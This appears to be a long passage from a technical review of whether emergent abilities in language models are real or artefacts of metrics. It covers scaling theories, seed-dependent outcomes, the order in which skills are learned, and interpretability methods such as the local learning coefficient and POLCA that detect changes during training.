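Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, then available in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped from one model size to another. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement looked gradual. With more test questions, every model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

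Berti and colleagues deny that the jumps disappeared. They point out that the edit-distance curves are irregular, that the match with the formula wasn't tested statistically, and that the plots for the enlarged test set have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10 to almost 100 percent looks modest. These are fair complaints about the plots. But a large rise in accuracy is consistent with the critique of the metric, which is only that the models needn't change suddenly to produce it. The more serious limitation is that the data include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't show whether p rose steadily across that gap.

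Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but by only one token. A model could also get the last digit of a sum right long before it can add, because that digit requires no carrying. Early gains in edit distance could come from such digits, and would then be little evidence of how the model learns to carry.

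Schaeffer and colleagues' second test used published BIG-Bench results. If emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under most reasonable metrics. They applied a score that divides the total rise in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, and at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump. Berti and colleagues consider the score's cutoff of 100 too strict, since results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent for four successive models score only 8.5. But the pattern also appears without the cutoff, in a list of emergent abilities that Wei labelled by hand. Jumps in that list appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92 percent of them were under exact match or multiple-choice grading. This share would be more informative if we knew what proportion of all the tasks use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that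 jumps could appear by chance, since some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations.

The researchers then created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. In networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but appeared to jump when they had to classify several images correctly to earn a point. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the reported jumps arose this way.

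The paper therefore concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly doesn't rule out real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributing the mirage entirely to the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Some jumps also matter even if the metric produces them. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a cyberattack that fails at the last step achieves nothing, so there is a reason to score cyber tests by full completion. For someone who depends on the result, going from 0.1 percent to 90 percent success is a real change, even if p rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people value. For forecasting, they recommend continuous metrics or a test set large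 enough to measure very low success rates.

### Multiple-choice questions

The formula p^k doesn't apply to MMLU, where the model only has to choose a letter. For such tests, the critique relies on a threshold. A model gets a point when the right option has the highest probability, so with two options, raising that option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a failure into a success.

A benchmark averages over many questions, however, and if they cross the threshold at different times, its accuracy rises gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses accuracy as the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ:

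A = P(Z > τ)

If a model's scores on different questions follow a bell curve, and an answer counts as correct when its score passes a threshold, accuracy rises from 16 to 84 percent as the mean score moves from one standard deviation below the threshold to one above it. The rise is sharp only when the spread of scores is small compared with how fast they improve. Thresholds alone therefore explain a jump on a varied exam less well than exact match explains a jump on long sums.

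Schaeffer and colleagues tested the threshold explanation on LaMDA, a Google model family. They chose tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reply that a model's Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. On a test with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option a probability of one quarter gets 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only scores below 0.75 indicate ability. Du and colleagues calculated similar baselines for the LaMDA tasks, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues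 had divided the score by the number of options, and concluded that only the largest model did better than guessing.

Their own experiment is stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested saved checkpoints on 12 datasets. Performance on eight of these improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a school mathematics problem set. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The question format is unlikely to be the reason, because performance improved from the start on a reading test with a similar format.

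Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval measurements with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score started improving earlier but beat the baseline of 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold. The jumps on these two benchmarks are therefore hard to attribute to the metric. The original criticism could still apply to the mathematics results, which the researchers measured only by exact match.

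Even so, this is a threshold and not the kind of sudden change that induction heads produce, because performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart, roughly 17 times the 2.5 billion or so tokens that the main rise in the in-context learning score took.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the dispute. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers fell even in models whose accuracy was still at chance, which supports the critique. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where accuracy rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together in smaller models and separated only at a certain size. A model can therefore assign more probability to the right answer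 without getting better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones, so the loss on the right answer is a poor test of whether a multiple-choice jump is real.

They also reported that jumps on three written tasks remained under metrics that give partial credit, and Berti and colleagues rely on this result. Some of those metrics can change abruptly themselves, which weakens this evidence. BLEU, a common score for translations, combines the match rates for sequences of one to four tokens and gives zero to an answer without a matching sequence of four. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE, another partial-credit metric, fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

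Later evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in validation loss, a continuous measure, as model size and the share of biographies changed. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found separate clusters of successful and unsuccessful training runs even with a continuous metric. However, Sun and Wang compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. That comparison would probably miss many real jumps, because the models differ in design and training, and averaging blurs together jumps that occur at different sizes. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

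### Training steps and model sizes

The curves in this dispute have different horizontal axes. Wei and colleagues compared separate models after training, while Olsson and colleagues followed individual models through training. The formula p^k applies in both settings because it requires only that p rises, but a finding in one setting doesn't establish the same result in the other.

The in-context learning score jumps during training as induction heads form, but it ends up about the same in small and large models. A plot of final scores against size would therefore show no jump beyond the step from one layer to two. Performance can also jump between model sizes without jumping during training. A 70-billion-parameter model may do well on MMLU while a 7-billion-parameter model scores near chance, even if the larger one learned gradually over most of its training. Schaeffer and colleagues compared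 models of different sizes in all their experiments, so their results don't directly test whether anything changes suddenly within a single training run.

Du and colleagues connect the two axes through pretraining loss. When performance is plotted against loss, their three models lie on the same curve, and the 28 smaller models they trained on at most 500 billion tokens mostly follow it too. On the four difficult tests, those smaller models stayed close to chance. If performance depends on loss, a jump between sizes can occur simply because only the larger model was trained to a loss below the threshold. Plotting against loss can also mislead. Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so a rise in performance over a narrow range of loss may have taken a large part of the training run.

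### The score behind the induction-head result

The in-context learning score is the difference between two average losses, so a threshold can't have produced its jump. The score also doesn't multiply success rates across tokens, so the exact-match argument doesn't apply. Three other choices could still affect how sudden the change looks.

The choice of token positions determines the size of the change. Positions 400 and 500 would give a much smaller score than 50 and 500, because the model already has plenty of context by position 400. But subtracting one smoothly changing curve from another can't create a step, so for any choice of positions, a step in the score means that at least one of the two losses changed quickly. The subtraction does make the plateau before the step look flatter. Both losses fall steeply early in training, and the score leaves out the improvement they share, so the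 model can be learning while the score stays flat. The bump in the ordinary loss curve is useful confirmation because it doesn't depend on any choice of positions.

A logarithmic time axis stretches early training and compresses the rest. For the full-scale models, the change took 1 or 2 percent of training, so it takes up 1 or 2 percent of an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width, the rise from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes up one doubling out of about 14, or 7 percent. This makes the formation of induction heads look less sudden than it was, but it makes late changes look more sudden. In a run of 143,000 steps, a slow rise over the second half would look as steep as an equal rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

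Sparse checkpoints are the most serious of these problems, but they can't make a change that lasts for most of training look sudden. In most of the full-scale models, much of the change falls between two neighbouring checkpoints. The score could have risen at a constant rate across that gap or within a small part of it, but either way the gap is a tiny share of the run. The sparse checkpoints don't show the shape of the rise or whether the heads formed just before it, so researchers have to rely on the small models for both.

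Token probability is continuous, but it can make a change look more sudden than the loss in nats does. Suppose the loss on a single token falls from 7 nats to 1 in six equal steps. The token's probability rises from 0.1 percent to 37 percent, and almost two thirds of that rise comes in the last step. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues found in token probability may therefore look sharper than they are. Plotting the same results as losses would test this. Grokking in modular addition passes that test, because the accuracy on unseen pairs rose and the loss on them dropped suddenly.

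*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous quantities, including word length and vocabulary use, change abruptly at the same time during training, and presents this as evidence of a real reorganisation. This agreement makes it less likely that the jump is an artefact of one metric, but it doesn't identify what changed inside the model.

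### What a smooth curve says about circuits

Showing that a metric produced a jump would refute the sharpness claim for that behaviour. It would provide little evidence for or against the circuit claim, because a circuit can form gradually, as the one for modular addition did. A smooth curve could also be the sum of many small jumps in different circuits, as Nanda and Lieberum suggested. Even if a jump remains under every continuous metric, a single circuit may not have caused it.

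The composition claim is the easiest to confuse with a metric artefact, because both involve a product. The product is inside the network in the induction circuit but in the scoring in exact match, where each additional correct token is already a visible improvement. Researchers can tell the two apart by scoring each part of an answer separately. If every part improves steadily, the network contains no hidden obstacle to explain.

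Tasks with several steps are harder to classify. If a problem takes ten steps, each building on the last, the problem itself requires a model to get all ten right, whatever metric is used. Multiplying the success rates of the steps still doesn't explain a sudden improvement in the steps themselves. Wei and colleagues argue that grading only the final answer may hide progress in multi-step reasoning, but can't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

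If a smooth measure exists, researchers can track progress from the model's outputs without understanding its circuits. The precursor claim would then be less important for such abilities, though no less likely to be true.

Berti and colleagues argue, following Krakauer and colleagues, that performance curves alone can't establish emergence, whether they are smooth or abrupt. They ask whether a compact internal mechanism accompanies the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether one can predict the behaviour from the mechanism without looking at the individual weights. Most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way.

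## From changes during training to jumps between models

Induction heads form within a single training run, whereas most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent are differences between finished models. Abrupt learning can produce such differences when training ends at a fixed point, because each model then either has the ability or lacks it. Larger models tend to learn sooner, as Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia, so models above some size learn the ability before training ends. A plot of finished models then shows a jump between two sizes, even if the smaller model would have learned the same thing with more training.

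The overall loss still needs explaining, because it falls smoothly during training and as models grow, which seems hard to reconcile with abilities that appear suddenly.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Nanda and Lieberum had speculated that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, gave a similar idea a mathematical form. They make three assumptions:

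1. What a model learns consists of separate units, which they call quanta. A unit can be a fact, an algorithm or some other skill, and a model either has it or doesn't.
2. Some skills lower the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequency with which predictions call for each skill follows a power law, so a few skills matter constantly and a very large number matter only rarely.

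If we rank the skills from most to least used, the share of predictions that need skill number k is

p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that each prediction needs just one skill, and that the loss on it is b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards. The average loss of a model with the first n skills is then

L(n) = a + (b − a) · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that depend on skills the model still lacks. For large n, it is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onwards, which is proportional to n^−α. The loss that the model can still remove therefore shrinks as a smooth power law, n^−α, even though the model learns each skill in a single step. If each skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the removable loss falls as N^−α, the usual form of a scaling law.

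Each step is too small to see. Learning the nth skill removes roughly α/n of the removable loss. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083, so the thousandth skill would remove less than 0.01 percent of that loss.

Benchmark scores can still jump if the benchmark depends on skills that are close together in the ranking. Suppose three models have room for the first 500, 1,000 and 2,000 skills. On a benchmark that needs skills 1,200 to 1,400, the two smaller models fail and the largest succeeds. On a benchmark that draws evenly on skills 1 to 2,000, the models score 25, 50 and 100 percent, in proportion to the number of skills they have.

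The theory assumes that models acquire each skill all at once but doesn't explain why. It would work equally well if the cause were composition, sparse attention or something else, so evidence for the theory isn't evidence for the composition claim.

### How well the theory fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to satisfy it. Each input contained 100 bits and a label that selected one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared across networks of increasing size, with each subtask learned only above a rough minimum size.

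This shows that the mechanism can work, but the speed of learning did not match the theory. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the removable loss should fall with training steps S as S^−α/(α+1). For these data the predicted exponent was 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of training steps. For Pythia, the theory instead overestimates the effect of training steps. It predicts an exponent of 0.077, while Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06.

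Language models also look less discrete than the theory suggests. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers explain this by supposing that several skills contribute to the same prediction. That explanation is hard to refute, because enough small skills can reproduce any gradual curve. The researchers say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

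Average loss can nevertheless hide abrupt changes in language models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) summarises results from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found such changes by splitting the loss by groups of examples. This supports the first assumption for some groups of examples, though not for everything a model learns.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and calculated the gradient of the loss on each. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same mechanism to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one consisting of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

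If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The researchers measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This agreement only weakly supports the theory, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial subtasks, where the true value was −1.4. The researchers also left out tokens that a model could predict by induction, partly because the method had trouble grouping them. As a result, the groups don't include induction, the one skill whose circuit is well understood.

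They were also limited by having only one training run for each model size. They point out that an apparently sharp drop in the loss on a token could be noise, and that several seeds per size would show whether the average falls smoothly.

### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size. In one task, they trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds and varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer.

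At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some models added the longer numbers well and others failed, although all had the same architecture and had learned the training task. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size. Researchers who train one model per size are likely to see something close to the most common result, so their plot can show a sudden threshold even though the odds of success change gradually.

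Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful run scores 95 percent and a failed run 5 percent, and that 1, 5 and 9 out of 10 seeds succeed at three model sizes.

| Model size | Successful seeds | Likeliest score of a single run | Average of all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 of 10 | 5% | 14% |
| Medium | 5 of 10 | 5% or 95%, equally likely | 50% |
| Large | 9 of 10 | 95% | 86% |

If someone plots one randomly chosen run out of the ten for each model size, there is an 81 percent chance that the plot shows a single jump from 5 to 95 percent. The jump is as likely to fall between the small and medium models as between the medium and large ones. There is also a 10 percent chance that a larger model appears to lose the ability. The average over all ten runs at each size rises steadily, from 14 to 50 to 86 percent.

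Averaging a few runs doesn't reliably solve the problem. If each new run of the small model has a 10 percent chance of success, three runs will all fail 73 percent of the time. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate, since 5 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 81 percent.

Zhao and colleagues found a real threshold in their addition experiments. No model with fewer than three layers, or with only one head per layer, was in a successful cluster. Above that minimum, the two clusters appeared abruptly, but most runs still failed until the models were larger. A model can therefore be large enough to learn an ability while still being much smaller than the size at which a typical run learns it.

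These failures differ from the late learning in Pythia. The failed models had fitted their training data, so chance apparently affected which solution they found, not only how long they took to find one. More training might still have changed some of them, as it does in grokking, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Checking the clusters with a continuous metric

Zhao and colleagues had scored addition by exact match, which could have turned small differences in accuracy per digit into two clusters. They therefore replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the right answer, averaged over the test examples:

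error = average over examples of max(loss on token 1, loss on token 2, …)

The error measure is the largest loss on any one token, because a failed sum may contain only one wrong digit, which an average over all the digits would obscure. Unlike exact match, this measure has no cutoff, so it changes only slightly when the loss on each token changes slightly.

The addition results still formed two clusters. A continuous measure can exaggerate differences, but it's hard to see how this one could produce two separate peaks from runs that were all about equally good, so the metric critique doesn't seem to hold for addition. The evidence is weaker for a second task, which involved counting, because the cluster of failed runs was more spread out.

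The researchers looked for the same pattern in larger language models, where training hundreds from scratch would have cost too much. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different random replacements.

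With 10 percent MMLU questions in the mixture, the smaller model's results fell into two clusters, one near 0 percent accuracy and the other at or above 25 percent, the level of guessing. The larger model consistently scored at or above the level of guessing. The distribution of the smaller model's loss also had more than one peak, which was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The gap between 0 and 25 percent mostly separates models that answer with a valid letter from models that don't. The jump reflects whether a model follows the question format and is weak evidence of what it knows about the 57 subjects. All the runs also shared the same pretrained lower layers, so we can't tell from them how much complete training runs would differ. The experiment shows that chance can divide otherwise similar language models into groups, but it doesn't show that chance explains the original MMLU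 jump.

In a third experiment, the models turned statements into questions. English turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front, but a model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Of the other training sentences, 90 percent favoured the correct rule. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent on test sentences where the two rules gave different questions. With six layers, most seeds scored 100 percent and some scored 0, because larger models applied one rule consistently, whether or not it was the right one.

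This result complicates the idea that a model either has a skill or lacks it. The models that scored 0 had learned something systematic but wrong. The random seed may determine which of two competing circuits forms. Zhao and colleagues did not examine the models' internals, so they can't say whether each cluster corresponds to a circuit.

### A stable order of skills

Chance may affect when a model learns a skill, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that the order in which skills are learned is fairly stable across models. They tested saved checkpoints of ten open models, from four families and with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simpler operations, such as translating a word and then putting it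 in capitals.

The researchers counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80 percent, then compared the order in which skills were learned for all 45 pairs of models. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and was lowest at 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to words, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation, and finally harder or combined tasks.

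The result depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead dated a skill to the checkpoint at which a model reached half or 80 percent of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. This objection is reasonable, but a fixed threshold is also biased, because hard tasks tend to cross 80 percent late in every model, even if learning begins at different times. Liu and colleagues also grouped the tasks that a model never learned at the end of its order, which raises the correlation when several models fail to learn the same tasks.

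Combined tasks appeared no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. If the three appeared in random order with no ties, the combined task would come last only a third of the time. This looks like composition, but scoring may explain some of it. A model that gets each of two operations right 85 percent of the time will get both right only 72 percent of the time if mistakes are independent. Both parts can therefore pass the threshold before the combined task does, even if the model needs no further learning to combine them. The composition claim is also about parts that are of little use alone, but translating a word is useful even without putting it in capitals.

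Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training by comparing its function vector with those of other tasks. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, the researchers computed function vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method needs a model that can already do the task. It describes how skills develop together but has not yet predicted an ability that no model has.

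Skills can appear in a stable order even if their timing is random, as long as the typical gap between two skills is larger than the variation between seeds. Suppose one skill usually appears around step 5,000 and another around step 60,000. Chance could shift each by thousands of steps without reversing them. Skills that usually appear close together would often swap order, which is consistent with a correlation of 0.81. The checkpoints were also tens of billions of tokens apart, so many swaps would not have been visible.

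The theory of Michaud and colleagues leads to the same expectation, because it ranks skills by frequency. If two skills are equally common and equally hard, which one a model learns first depends only on chance. Baherwani and colleagues found that models with different seeds did learn equally difficult parts of their artificial bit problem in different orders.

Liu and colleagues compared different models, not different seeds of the same model, so they didn't measure this variation directly. They cite van der Wal and colleagues, who found consistent phases of learning across 50 Pythia training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Running the 91 tasks on those models would show which parts of the order vary by chance from seed to seed.

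### Jumps between frontier models in 2026

Some recent jumps between frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are larger than anything in these experiments. The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the highest score among frontier models available at the test's release in March was 0.5 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation measured about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparison.

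Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no comparable jump. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. A combined score can rise steadily while individual benchmarks jump at different times, just as average loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. Abilities that improve gradually would also produce a steady index, so the index doesn't show that the underlying abilities are discrete.

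The ARC-AGI-3 scores may reflect fairly steady progress. Treated as success rates, they imply that the odds of success rose from about 0.005 at the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 0.43 in July and 1.7 by September. The odds grew two- to threefold per month in both periods. Three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, but they show how improvement at a roughly constant rate can look sudden when the first score is close to zero.

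No one has traced this jump, or any similar jump between frontier models, to a circuit. Besides size, developers also changed the training data, the reinforcement learning that rewards models for successful results, and the tools that models can use. The harness also affects scores. On the day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, the ARC Prize Foundation also measured it at 99.9 percent on a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. That 37-point difference, with no change to the model's weights, is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the scores above.

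The methods that worked for Pythia would be difficult to apply here. Baherwani and colleagues could patch an attention pattern into the previous checkpoint because both checkpoints came from the same run, and each head in one corresponded to the same head in the other. Heads in models from different companies don't correspond in this way. To look for a circuit behind such a jump, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints from a single model's training, all tested with the same harness and tools.

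## Detecting a change inside the model without knowing the circuit

Even with closely spaced checkpoints, researchers have to decide what to measure. Olsson and colleagues could follow induction heads through training because they knew where such a head should attend. Computing restricted loss requires knowing even more, because it depends on the finished network's key frequencies. Researchers can't design measures like these without knowing the mechanism behind an ability, and for a new ability they usually don't know it.

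Developmental interpretability is the study of how mechanisms form and change during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares analysing finished models to an autopsy and argues that researchers who watch training could intervene before a harmful behaviour develops. To detect an unknown ability, they would need a signal that appears whenever a network reorganises itself, whatever it is learning. One candidate measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Researchers could also split the loss into many separate curves, or check whether the losses on different examples start to move together.

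### How freely the weights can change

Many changes to a network's weights leave its loss the same. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, deals with models that have this kind of freedom and measures it with the local learning coefficient (LLC). Take a setting of the weights where the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

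V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and a logarithmic factor is left out. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. A low LLC therefore means that the weights have a lot of freedom, and in that sense the model is simple.

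Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout training. At each checkpoint, they let a noisy version of gradient descent wander around the saved weights, with a pull that kept it close. They then compared the average loss along the way with the loss at the starting point:

estimated λ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

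Here n is the number of data samples, and β sets how strongly the search is biased toward low loss. The loss rises less when the weights have more freedom. Each direction in which the loss curves like w² adds about 1/2, however steep the curve is, because the search stays closer to the bottom of a steeper valley.

The researchers divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve was briefly flat. They took this idea from Bayesian inference, which for n samples favours solutions with a low value of

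n · loss + λ · ln n

If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but an LLC 10 higher, the Bayesian posterior favors the simpler solution up to about 9,100 samples and the more accurate one beyond that. Nobody has established that gradient descent generally behaves this way, though an earlier study of small autoencoders found rapid transitions under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

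In a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues found five stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Using token positions, and common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | First part of the induction circuit: previous-token heads |
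| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, with a rise in in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, for reasons the researchers could not determine. This fall began about 2,000 steps before the stage in which induction heads form, so the LLC changed direction before in-context learning improved sharply. But it would have been hard to use as a warning. Raising an alarm at every flat point would have produced four alarms, the last before a stage in which the researchers found nothing. A flat point is also recognisable only after the curve has passed it, and the LLC doesn't indicate which ability is forming.

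The heads that later formed the circuit showed an earlier sign of the change. Between steps 900 and 6,500, they began to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal vectors, before outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. This supports the precursor claim, but the researchers knew which heads to examine only because they had identified the finished circuit.

Their second model, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear function from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, while its in-context learning got worse on unusually large inputs. The LLC fell during this period, and many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. A drop in robustness like this would be easy to miss in the average loss. The LLC showed that something had changed, but the researchers had to test the model on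 unusual inputs to learn what.

The LLC is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates anyway and found similar stages with other random seeds. They did not show that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence as largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in the LLC to known events after training. They add that nobody has demonstrated using the LLC to predict such events.

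### Measuring one head or one kind of text

A single number for the whole model can't show where a change is taking place. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore computed the LLC for one attention head at a time in the same kind of two-layer model, keeping all other weights fixed. They also varied the text on which they measured the loss.

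The curves for different heads were similar early in training and then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types, such as previous-token heads and induction heads, that they had assigned by studying what the heads do. In the second layer, heads with a low LLC tended to follow simple rules like induction or matching brackets, while heads with a high LLC had memorised many common token sequences.

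The two induction heads had almost the same LLC at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher LLC when measured on computer code. This suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues tested this by ablating each head and looking at the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these did involve more punctuation and special characters.

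They also report a previously undescribed circuit that helps predict common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. An unexpected pattern in the LLC of some first-layer heads, measured on text generated by a one-layer model, led them to it. This is the best evidence that the method can reveal something researchers weren't looking for. Still, they needed further experiments to recognise the circuit, and they grouped the heads using curves from the whole of training, so neither result was available while the heads were forming.

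Wang and colleagues can't guarantee the accuracy of their estimates, because the true LLC of a transformer is unknown. They expect the ranking of the heads to be more reliable than the values. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each head needs its own search at every checkpoint, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads. Barez and colleagues say that researchers can estimate the ordinary LLC at scale but have demonstrated the single-head version only on toy models.

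### Splitting the loss by example and direction

The simplest way to look for small jumps that the average loss hides is to plot the loss on each example separately and group the curves that drop at the same time. But one prediction can depend on several skills. To write a digit of a sum, a model has to add two digits and sometimes also carry a one, so the loss on that digit combines improvements in both skills.

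Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such improvements by the direction in which the weights move. Their method, POLCA, takes saved checkpoints and a set of examples and works as follows:

1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Discard those along which the average loss doesn't fall over the whole run.
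2. For each example, multiply the slope of its loss along a direction by the distance the weights moved that way, and add a correction for curvature. This gives the part of the change in loss that belongs to that direction.
3. Add these parts up over time to get a separate loss curve for each example in each direction.
4. Group examples whose curves have similar shapes, and look at what they have in common.

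A hidden breakthrough, in their terms, is a change that begins after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry, about what random selection would give. With POLCA, the figure was 97 percent. An older method that splits the loss by individual weights reached 79 percent. About 36 percent of POLCA's groups contained a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

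The 97 percent figure is for the best group, and POLCA regroups the examples for every direction, which gives it more chances to produce a good one. It also leaves out examples that a direction doesn't help, nearly half of them on average. Even so, a group made up almost entirely of carries is unlikely to be an accident, and the method had no information about carrying.

It is less certain that the model learned carrying abruptly, because splitting a smooth change by direction can produce steps. A car that follows a bend at constant speed stops moving north and starts moving east. Similarly, the weights could turn from one direction to another while the loss on an example falls steadily, and the curve for each direction would still show a jump. The ordinary loss on the carrying examples was smoother than the curves for single directions. Researchers could test a direction by undoing the movement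 along it in the trained model. If the model lost the ability to carry but could still add digits, that direction would correspond to a real part of the mechanism.
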